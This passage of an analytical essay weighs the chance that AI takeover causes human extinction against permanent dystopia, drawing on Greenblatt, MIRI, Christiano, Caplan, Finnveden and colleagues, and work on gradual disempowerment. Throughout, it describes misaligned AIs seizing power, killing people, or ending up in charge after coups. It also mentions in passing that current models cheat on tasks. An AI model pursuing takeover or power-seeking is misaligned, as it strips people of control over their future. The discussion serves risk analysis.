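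AIs might also want to kill people for its own sake. Much of what an AI is trained on involves humans, so it could end up with strange preferences about them, or someone could use killing humans as a threat. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably stop caring about something so specific. He gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction.

The takeover itself could kill people too. A weak AI might need to kill most of the population to win or to keep power afterwards, while a very strong one might not need to kill anyone. Failed attempts by other AIs could also cause mass deaths. But an AI might want human allies for a while. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from these causes at 5%.

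| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |
| Total | 24%, rounded to 25% | About half of people die on average |

The three extinction figures do add up to 24%. Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because humanity can die out only once, and Greenblatt gives the 5% on the condition that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance of extinction is

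1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.22

The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. He estimates that in the 75% of takeovers without extinction, about 35% of people would die on average. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, bringing the expected share of people killed in a takeover to about 51%.

Greenblatt's definitions matter more than his rounding. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent until they are effectively someone else. A world full of such people would count as extinction, though "dystopia" might be a better word for it. He includes only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover, and excludes cases in which people freely choose to become something inhuman.

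### Would an AI care even slightly?

The 85% figure affects the result more than any other number, and it is Greenblatt's guess. A commenter on his post accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt's calculation used that estimate, AIs would have no motive to spare people in 85–90% of takeovers. Nearly all of these would end in extinction, so the result would be close to MIRI's view.

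The commenter thinks that an AI aligned well enough to really care about humans probably wouldn't take over in the first place. The commenter considers payment from aliens the most likely route to survival, but gives it only a 5–10% chance. The aliens would have to care about humans in particular, rather than being just as happy with a trillion contented beings of some other kind.

Another commenter, below the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and an AI with a weak preference for human survival might still prefer the galaxy.

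Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up a little when a decision comes up. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare us. But he says people often have other motives, and even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter doubts that people are a good guide to AI on this point. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has observed how a system with that much power makes such choices.

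Present systems offer weak evidence that completely alien goals are less likely than they used to seem. Hutchinson notes that a decade ago it seemed plausible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all. Today's language models can usually work out what someone wants from a brief, vague request. When their goals differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete a task. However, MIRI is right that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics.

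In a separate reply on their book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared about us would have to care in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change us. They imagine it holding humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or steering our development to suit its own odd tastes. In another example, it moves everyone into a simulation, where the first people to master the controls become permanent dictators.

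These examples are a strong argument against expecting a pleasant life under AI rule, but a much weaker one for expecting extinction, because people survive in most of them. On the wide count, they are dystopias. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples aren't predictions and they don't expect events to go this way at all. But every case in which an AI cares about us in the wrong way and keeps us alive makes dystopia more likely relative to extinction.

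### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Several people who have considered Greenblatt's argument think a future in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, even though his average is 50%. Levin, who responded to it in 2026, expects that either few people or almost everyone would die. People would fight an AI that tried to boil the oceans, and then either the AI would lose or it would have a strong reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to work until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it is defeated. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, which usually kill either nobody or everyone on board.

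He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully compare what it would give up by sparing us with what it could gain from distant galaxies. He says that when current systems defy people, they often seem to have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or that an AI keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. From this he concludes that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. That figure follows if the first two groups are the takeovers and about half of people die in the second:

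(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

The first group, which makes up 78% of these takeovers, includes both extinction and cases where an AI keeps a few thousand people in a zoo. Combining the two hardly changes an estimate of deaths, but it matters a great deal for the comparison with dystopia, because a permanent human zoo counts as a dystopia. Levin's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover could therefore be anywhere up to 78%.

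MacAskill is much more optimistic about survival. If AI disempowers humanity, he thinks the chance that humans will still exist after 2100 is more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. His estimate isn't quite comparable with Greenblatt's. MacAskill believes people would feel fairly content in most disempowerment scenarios, so he seems to include gradual and peaceful losses of control as well as violent takeovers. His estimate also stops at 2100, while Greenblatt counts deaths for 300 years.

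Levin may be right that intermediate outcomes are rare, but which extreme is more likely still depends on how strong the AI is and whether it has any reason to keep people alive. MIRI's 90% requires great confidence that it would have no such reason, and Soares's own concession about a small human future makes that confidence hard to justify. Greenblatt's 25% isn't well established either, because it depends heavily on one guess. But his argument does show that we can't assume extinction would follow once an AI is in control.

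### What earlier cases suggest

Another approach is to start with how often comparable events have caused extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects groups of past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses them to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that it would control.

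Different ways of combining the cases put the chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The estimates for control of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16–26%. On this evidence, AGI would probably gain a great deal of control without causing extinction.

The most alarming cases involve the rise of a much more intelligent species. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats. The share was as high as 67% by one of his measures, but the average across all his measures for this group is below 7%. The horses and orangutans that MIRI and the book use as analogies also fit the broader pattern, since humans have taken most of what they had without wiping them out. Soares answers that horses survive because some people like having them around, and that we keep cows only because we can't yet make anything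 better from the same atoms. A superintelligence would not have this technical limit.

New inventions are a less informative group, because none has ever caused human extinction. To get a probability above zero from a record of no disasters, Freitas-Groff starts with an assumption about the risk and updates it. With the assumption he chose, the estimated risk from the next invention after *n* harmless ones is

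0.5 / (n + 1)

After 81 harmless inventions, this is still 0.6%. Most of that number comes from the starting assumption, as he acknowledges.

Dividing one of his results by the other wouldn't give the chance that a takeover would kill everyone, because the second measures a share of resources. AGI could control a quarter of them without seizing power, and people might even be better off in that case. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and recommends it only as a starting point. It supports the modest conclusion that extinction isn't the usual result when a more capable newcomer arrives, but none of the earlier newcomers was as capable as a superintelligence would be.

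### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 that separate death from other ways of losing the future. They are now old for AI forecasts, but few others make this distinction so clearly. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This had three parts:

- AI takeover: 22%.
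- Mass death for other reasons, such as a more destructive war: 9%.
- Other failures during rapid technological change: 15%. His examples were humanity driving itself crazy, making unwise commitments or creating a permanent dystopia.

He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die in the same period, with 11% from takeover and 9% from the other causes of mass death. All of these deaths fall within the 46%, so the chance that the future is lost but most people live is

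46% − 20% = 26%

Of this, 11 percentage points come from takeovers that most people survive and 15 from the other failures. Christiano therefore thought most people were as likely to survive a takeover as to die in one.

"Most humans die" means that more than half do, which could leave billions alive, so the 20% is an upper limit on extinction in his figures. If we use it as the extinction figure anyway, dystopia is more likely on the wide count, with a share of 26 out of 46, or 0.57. On the narrow count, only the 15% for other failures could include dystopias. Even if all of that were human tyranny, dystopia's share would be 15 out of 35, or 0.43, and extinction would be more likely.

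A more realistic version has to guess how many of the mass-death outcomes are extinction. Suppose half of the 20% is extinction and a third of the 15% for other failures is tyranny. The narrow share is then 5 out of 15, or 0.33. The wide share is at least 26 out of 36, or 0.72, even if we leave out disasters that kill most people but not everyone. Extinction is again more likely than dystopia on the narrow count and less likely on the wide one. If tyranny made up more than two-thirds of the other failures, dystopia would be more likely on both.

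The wide count also includes all 26% as dystopia, which Christiano might not accept. He said a world governed by AI may not be objectively terrible, but he expected it to be pretty bad on average. He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, saying he might give 33% one day and 66% another. Another participant in the discussion had reached similar numbers, but suspected the agreement mostly showed how little such estimates mean.

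### How low the chance of extinction has to be

On the wide count, we can work out how deadly a takeover would have to be for extinction to remain likelier than dystopia. Let *t* be the chance of an AI takeover and *s* the chance that it kills everyone. Let *x* be the chance of extinction from all other causes and *d* the chance of dystopia by all other routes. If every takeover with survivors is a dystopia, then dystopia is likelier when

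t(1 − s) + d > ts + x

which is the same as

s < 1/2 + (d − x) / 2t

Suppose the chance of takeover is 10% and dystopia can't arise in any other way. If other causes add 0.1% to the chance of extinction, dystopia is likelier than extinction if a takeover has less than a 49.5% chance of killing everyone. If they add 1%, the threshold is 45%. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, counted entirely as extinction, it falls to 33%. Greenblatt's estimate of 25% and MacAskill's more optimistic 20% or less are below all of these thresholds, while MIRI's 90% is far above them.

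On the narrow count, which treats only permanent human tyranny as dystopia, an AI takeover can add only to the chance of extinction. If the chance of takeover is 10% and the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1%, the total chance of extinction is 2.6% using Greenblatt's figure for the chance of extinction after a takeover, and 9.1% using MIRI's. Permanent human tyranny would have to be more likely than that for dystopia to be more likely than extinction.

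## Could an oppressive regime last forever?

A human tyranny is an unrecoverable dystopia only if it meets four conditions. Somebody has to establish the regime, it has to gain control of the whole world, life under it has to be bad enough to destroy most of the future's value, and it must never end. The chance of all four is

P(dystopia) = P(arises) × P(worldwide) × P(bad enough) × P(never ends)

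where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a regime capable of attempting world conquest arises this century, a 25% chance that it succeeds, a 50% chance that its rule is bad enough, and a 10% chance that it is permanent. These invented figures give a 0.5% chance of dystopia. That is well below 2.6%, the chance of extinction if AI takeover has a 10% chance and Greenblatt is right about how often it would kill everyone. If the regime had a 60% chance of being permanent, the chance of dystopia would be 3%, and it would be more likely than extinction.

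There have been many cruel regimes, but none has ruled the whole world, and all of them could end. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a regime could become global and permanent.

### How past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the worst governments of the twentieth century were bound to fall or the world got lucky. He looks at totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature and control almost every part of life. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China together killed more than 100 million civilians.

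Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes softened only after they died. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and let the Party officially recognise Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised Communists everywhere. His colleagues later removed him and stopped public discussion of the Party's mistakes, but they didn't bring back mass murder. Reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find as that generation aged, and in 1985 the Party made Mikhail Gorbachev, then 54, its leader. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power soon after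 Mao's death and moved towards a market economy.

Popular revolt did little to change either regime. Caplan points out that both were very secure while they starved millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders changed course because they were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

They lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad, and senior officials were the most likely to see them first-hand. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and eventually becomes so weak that its rivals can remove it. A totalitarian state with free neighbours therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to a better way of life and falling behind.

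### Why a world tyranny might be more stable

A totalitarian world government wouldn't have to make this choice. Its officials would have no better country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the world of the twentieth century, although any state that liberalised would make the others look bad.

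Technology might deal with the problem of succession. Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance to make much difference, because these regimes could already frighten ordinary people, and the danger came from secret doubters inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose the doubters, and drugs or genetic engineering might make a whole population docile. If leaders stopped ageing, they would rarely need successors. Caplan finds it reasonable to believe that, with good enough medicine, Stalin and Mao would still be in power today.

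Some evidence suggests that ageing deserves less weight than this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons before ageing would remove them, so a cure for ageing would leave most causes of collapse in place.

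Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian regime will come to rule the whole world within the next ten centuries and then stay in power for at least ten more. This is his "unconditional probability", given everything he knew in 2008. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and he also gives estimates for particular circumstances. In a post for Econlib (2008), he adds that such an outcome is "probably more likely than most people think".

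| Circumstances | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None specified | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall over the 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, nearly all the danger comes from countries merging. They also imply at most a 20% chance that the number of countries falls to one, because 25% of 20% is already the full 5%. This is hard to reconcile with Caplan's remark, in the same chapter, that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If world government had even a 50% chance of emerging, and left only one independent country, the total risk would be at least 12.5%.

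Caplan's 5% also covers 1,000 years, not just this century. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5% per century, and he thought world government improbable in the immediate future. Even 0.5% would be five times the 0.1% suggested earlier for extinction from causes other than AI. But his estimate includes regimes that fall after ten centuries, which are not permanent. On the other hand, it leaves out ordinary authoritarian governments, which have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. Their people can be prosperous enough that contact with the outside world does these governments little harm, and a permanent authoritarian government might be bad enough to count as a dystopia.

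Caplan also worries that people might create a world government to prevent other catastrophes. If he is right, some ways of reducing the chance of extinction would make dystopia more likely.

### Seizing power with AI

Caplan expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard for a country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

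MacAskill is much more worried about this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks advanced AI will probably cause explosive technological progress, which could soon turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Caplan's reply works only if rivals can copy a breakthrough before its owner can exploit it, and faster progress would give them less time to do so.

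AI might also let a much smaller group, or even one person, seize extreme and lasting power, which is called an AI-enabled human takeover. Coups have often succeeded because soldiers or police joined them or chose not to stop them. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime could protect itself by giving the jobs of soldiers and police to loyal AI systems. The same systems could help someone take power, since a plotter with an automated army would need few accomplices, and few people would be in a position to refuse an order.

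Hutchinson suggests that the speed of AI progress affects this risk. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, people would have little chance to work out how to control it or use it for their own ends. If it took a very long time, governments could adapt. At an intermediate speed, ambitious people might have time to make plans while governments were too slow to stop them.

An attempted coup might also put AI systems in power instead of the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about how a small group could seize power with AI, argues that the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily have people control those AIs at the same time. If the coup succeeded and the AIs handed power to the plotters, that would be evidence that AI systems do what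 people tell them. More coup attempts would therefore increase the chance of human tyranny, but could also increase the chance of extinction, because some would end in AI takeover.

Even if one person gained control of the world, the result might not be terrible. The ruler could give up power later or think hard about how to use it. MacAskill is pessimistic because people who seek and win that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and because they wouldn't have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

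He doubts that most people under such a ruler would secretly dislike the regime, as many do in *The Handmaid's Tale*. A government that could choose the preferences of future AIs and future children could create subjects who never wanted to rebel, and would then not need to spy on or terrorise them. Some would say that a regime whose subjects are content by design isn't bad enough to meet the third condition.

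### Keeping power with AI

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a regime could become permanent. They assume AGI exists, defining it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution with enough power could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The first step is to record the values in enough detail. Written laws and scriptures leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. A regime could instead store an AI that understood its founders' aims, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's mind, and consult it on hard cases. MacAskill compares this to being able to summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

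The regime then has to stop this record from decaying. Digital information can survive random damage if there are several copies and the majority version replaces any copy that differs. Suppose each copy of a single bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true if a meteor destroys the building holding all the copies. The regime would therefore spread them around the world, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

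Next, the regime needs AI systems that will enforce these values. Developers can't yet reliably choose an AI's goals, but Finnveden and colleagues think the regime would face an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI. It could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods, and it might settle for AIs whose values were only close to its own. If nobody solves even the easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, and the narrow count doesn't include that as a dystopia.

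Perfect copying wouldn't stop an AI from changing its mind as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If some philosophical argument kept changing the AIs' values, the regime could forbid anyone to study it. It could even halt all technological progress, so that its AIs never met a situation the regime's founders hadn't considered.

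Finally, the regime has to survive disasters and rebellions. AIs don't catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored energy they could outlast the years of darkness that follow a large asteroid impact. If AIs also did all the essential work, people couldn't bring the government down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI to watch each person.

In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times what the world economy produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price falls of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and they expect AI to make the world far richer. They also doubt that a regime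 would have to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building powerful weapons and from leaving for space.

A regime that didn't need human workers could in principle kill its subjects and replace them with loyal AIs. The paper mentions this possibility but describes it as far more than stability would require.

They are confident that a regime could store its values and withstand disruption, but less confident that it could build loyal AIs and keep them loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every way an AI's values might shift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth and accepted complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

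These claims are mostly about what would be possible, rather than how likely anyone is to do it. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that they could never change. But a regime could become permanent without any single decision to make it permanent, if its rulers kept making it a little more secure.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point in his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it is still a theoretical argument about machines that nobody has built.

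### How small the risk of collapse must be

It would be very hard for a regime to last forever. If it has a constant chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of surviving for *T* years is e^(−hT). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same formula for the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

We can roughly estimate *h* for a totalitarian regime from Hitler's 12 years in power, Mao's 27 and the 74 years from the Russian Revolution to the end of the Soviet Union. That makes three endings in 113 years, or about 2.7% a year. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but 2% is a reasonable starting point.

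A regime with a 2% yearly risk of collapse has a 13% chance of lasting a century and about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.00007%, nearly 30,000 times lower. So if future tyrannies resemble past ones, none will be permanent.

A constant risk is a fair assumption only while the regime faces the same threats. If AI removed them one after another, the risk would fall over time. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a new world government might be secure for only 10 years at first, but they could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

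The table shows how much the speed of this process matters. In every row the risk of collapse starts at 2% a year.

| What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2% | 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
| It halves every 200 years | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| It halves every 100 years | 6% | 6% |
| It halves every 20 years | 56% | 56% |

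A regime that halves its yearly risk of collapse every 20 years is more likely than not to last forever, even if it starts out only as secure as the Soviet Union was. But the risk has to keep falling. If it stopped falling at 1 in 100,000 a year, the regime would have at best a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

The risk to the regime could also rise. Hutchinson notes that new technologies have often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring new technologies unusually quickly. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if all power were in one place. The regime's own AIs might turn against it. Technology would stop causing surprises once nothing important was left to invent, but the regime would have to survive until then or halt research.

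Nobody knows which row of the table would apply to a world tyranny with advanced AI. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the first row and 10% to the last. The chance that the regime lasts a million years is then 5.6%, all of it from the last row. An estimate of permanence therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a regime is to remove nearly every cause of collapse, and the average lifespan of past dictatorships tells us little about that.

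If the world has the same small chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% over 1,000 years, though only about 7% by 2100. This doesn't show that permanent tyranny is likely, because the permanent state could be a good one, such as a democracy that protects basic rights.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that even a very stable power would meet rival civilisations from other parts of the universe in roughly a billion years. He concludes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that "forever just isn't at issue here". "Forever" may be the wrong word, but a tyranny that lasted a billion years would last hundreds of thousands of times longer than any past civilisation, which is permanent enough for most purposes.

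### Space settlement as a point of no return

Conquest has been one of the main ways governments have fallen, but it might become impossible between star systems. MacAskill suggests that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. The original division of the stars, whether by a race, an auction or a treaty, would then shape the rest of history.

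This could happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

The resources of our own solar system might matter even earlier. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could use them to gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. It could then dominate its rivals without fighting. The essay therefore suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources there.

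A commenter on Hutchinson's post argued that the values of the earliest space missions would probably become permanent. Hutchinson doubts that the first settlers would keep their advantage, because faster probes launched later could overtake them. Her point is strongest if technology keeps improving for a long time after the first launch, and weaker if AI has already brought spacecraft close to the speed of light, since later probes could hardly go any faster.

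Space settlement might also prevent a world tyranny. If star systems are easy to defend, a dictator who already controls all of them could keep them, but one who controls only half could never conquer the rest. Independent settlements would also let a regime's subjects compare their lives with life outside it again, and Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes can't withstand that comparison. A tyrant would therefore have to gain control before rivals left the solar system.

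### Do long-run effects wash out?

Hutchinson gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone could determine the distant future. The effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years and even more so over centuries or millennia. Many people have tried to cause lasting change and failed completely. Extinction looks like an exception, because a species that has died out doesn't come back. Her objection is mainly about whether we can predictably improve the distant future, but it also applies to a dictator trying to control what happens in 10,000 years.

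She isn't sure how far to trust this intuition, because it comes from a world in which everyone dies and nobody can make exact copies of a mind. She expects superintelligent AI to change the world beyond recognition. MacAskill makes a similar point with the analogy of a ball rolling across a landscape. The ball may cross many hills, but it eventually settles in a valley, so we can't conclude that it will never stop just because it is still moving.

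Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, questions whether survival is the only outcome likely to become permanent. Preventing extinction today has an enormous effect on the distant future only if the risk is high now and will later become extremely low. If the risk stayed high, we would only delay extinction briefly. People who expect the risk to fall usually say that humanity will spread through space, where no single disaster can reach everyone. But the same distance may also protect institutions from whatever would have changed them. Millwood accepts that someone could reasonably expect only survival to become permanent.

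This reply shows that lasting institutions are possible, but survival still has an advantage over tyranny. Humanity survives if even one settlement does, whereas a tyranny over everyone ends as soon as one settlement breaks free and can defend itself. If each of 1,000 settlements independently has a 1% chance of ever breaking free, the tyranny has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping them all.

Finnveden and colleagues answer that settlements could stay loyal without any contact with one another if every expedition carries AIs with exactly the same stable values. They also mention an alternative in which settlements vary and compete, as Hanson has described. The outcome depends on whether the regime can make its AIs reliable enough before the first ships leave. A regime could avoid the problem by never letting anyone leave, but the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years.

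Permanent tyranny is therefore possible in principle, but on the narrow count it is still hard to argue that it is more likely than extinction. Suppose that human takeover and AI takeover each have a 10% chance, and that half of human takeovers would be bad enough to count. More than 52% of those bad regimes would have to be permanent for the chance of dystopia to exceed the 2.6% chance of extinction. The arguments for feasibility are strong enough that permanence should be taken seriously, but they don't support a figure that high, because a ruler would also have to want a permanent regime and build it without a serious mistake. Someone who thinks permanent human tyranny is more likely than extinction would need to believe that human takeover is considerably more likely than AI takeover, or that an AI takeover would hardly ever kill everyone.

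## Could a permanently bad future arise without a tyrant?

Humanity could end up in a lasting bad future that nobody planned, whereas a permanent tyranny needs a ruler who wants to keep power forever and succeeds. People might gradually hand control to AI systems, or they might build a rich, peaceful society that overlooks some enormous wrong or misses almost everything worth having. The narrow count of dystopias leaves out nearly all of these futures, but they could make up most of the wide count.

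### Losing control a little at a time

In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system tried to seize control, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". In Jedlička's summary of the idea in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), human influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually declines as AI systems become more capable than human experts.

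Until now, the people who run companies and governments have had practical reasons to look after everyone else. Employers need workers, and rulers need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Cultures have faced a similar limit, since beliefs that left their followers too poor or ill to work would have died out with them. AI that did every job better and more cheaply would remove all these reasons. The process might then go like this:

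1. Companies replace their workers with AI. They then let AI make the decisions too, because waiting for human managers slows them down.
2. Governments get most of their revenue from automated companies and use AI as officials and police. Ignoring citizens now costs them very little.
3. AI systems produce most of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas that harm people can spread more easily, including the idea that AI should have more power.
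4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People without an income have little political influence, and a government that doesn't need them has little reason to protect what they own.

Competition speeds this up. Suppose one company tells its AI to gain as much market share as possible, and another gives its AI the same goal but adds that people must stay in charge. The first company will tend to grow faster, even if both AIs do exactly what their owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its developers' intentions isn't enough to prevent disempowerment.

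Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this argument for most people but doubts that it applies to everyone. Workers would lose their wages, but some humans would still own the companies and the computers. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AIs did earn wages, people could build more of them until competition drove wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax those wages. The owners would also be the customers, so they would influence which AI-made culture succeeded.

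Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose power. If alignment were solved, they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading and agree to stop. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power, in which a few people keep control and everyone else loses it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If those two dangers had a combined probability of 20%, his guess would imply a probability of about 2% for that future.

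Ownership might protect people less than Davidson suggests, because it depends on a government willing to enforce it. Someone who lives on investments and loses them may have nothing, while a worker who loses her savings can earn more. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He adds that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The kings don't illustrate gradual loss well, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II fled an invasion. The aristocrats are a better example, though they didn't become destitute when they lost influence.

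Davidson describes a scenario without a tyrant that he finds more convincing than he expected. About 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival countries and regions, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers choose AIs that flatter them and play down future risks. It becomes respectable to let AIs spend resources on their own projects, even pointless ones. People who object are less keen to found AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks each year. Power is spread so widely that no small group could end this by agreeing to stop.

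Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but people often react to a danger before it arrives. Savers who believe their bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to leave them powerless may organise against it while they still have jobs and votes.

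This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but resistance wouldn't necessarily make the outcome better. Jedlička expects that the approach of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict. A government might then become tyrannical by using the unrest to justify emergency powers and never giving them up.

Gradual disempowerment also can't be counted entirely as dystopia, because its possible outcomes fall into different categories. If a few owners keep control and oppress everyone else, the result is a human tyranny and belongs in both counts. If AIs end up in charge and people live on in a bad or nearly worthless world, it belongs only in the wide count. If AI-run industry uses up the land and energy that people need, humanity goes extinct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long,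 but MacAskill expects them to survive most kinds of disempowerment, at least until 2100. They could both be right if people lived comfortably for a century and then dwindled.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

For most of history, people lived among slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, and many saw nothing wrong with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future society could make mistakes just as serious even if it were rich, free and happy.

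Moorhouse and MacAskill start from a future they call "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would be delighted with this future. Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what could still be wrong with it, or with a society that looked much like it to the people living there.

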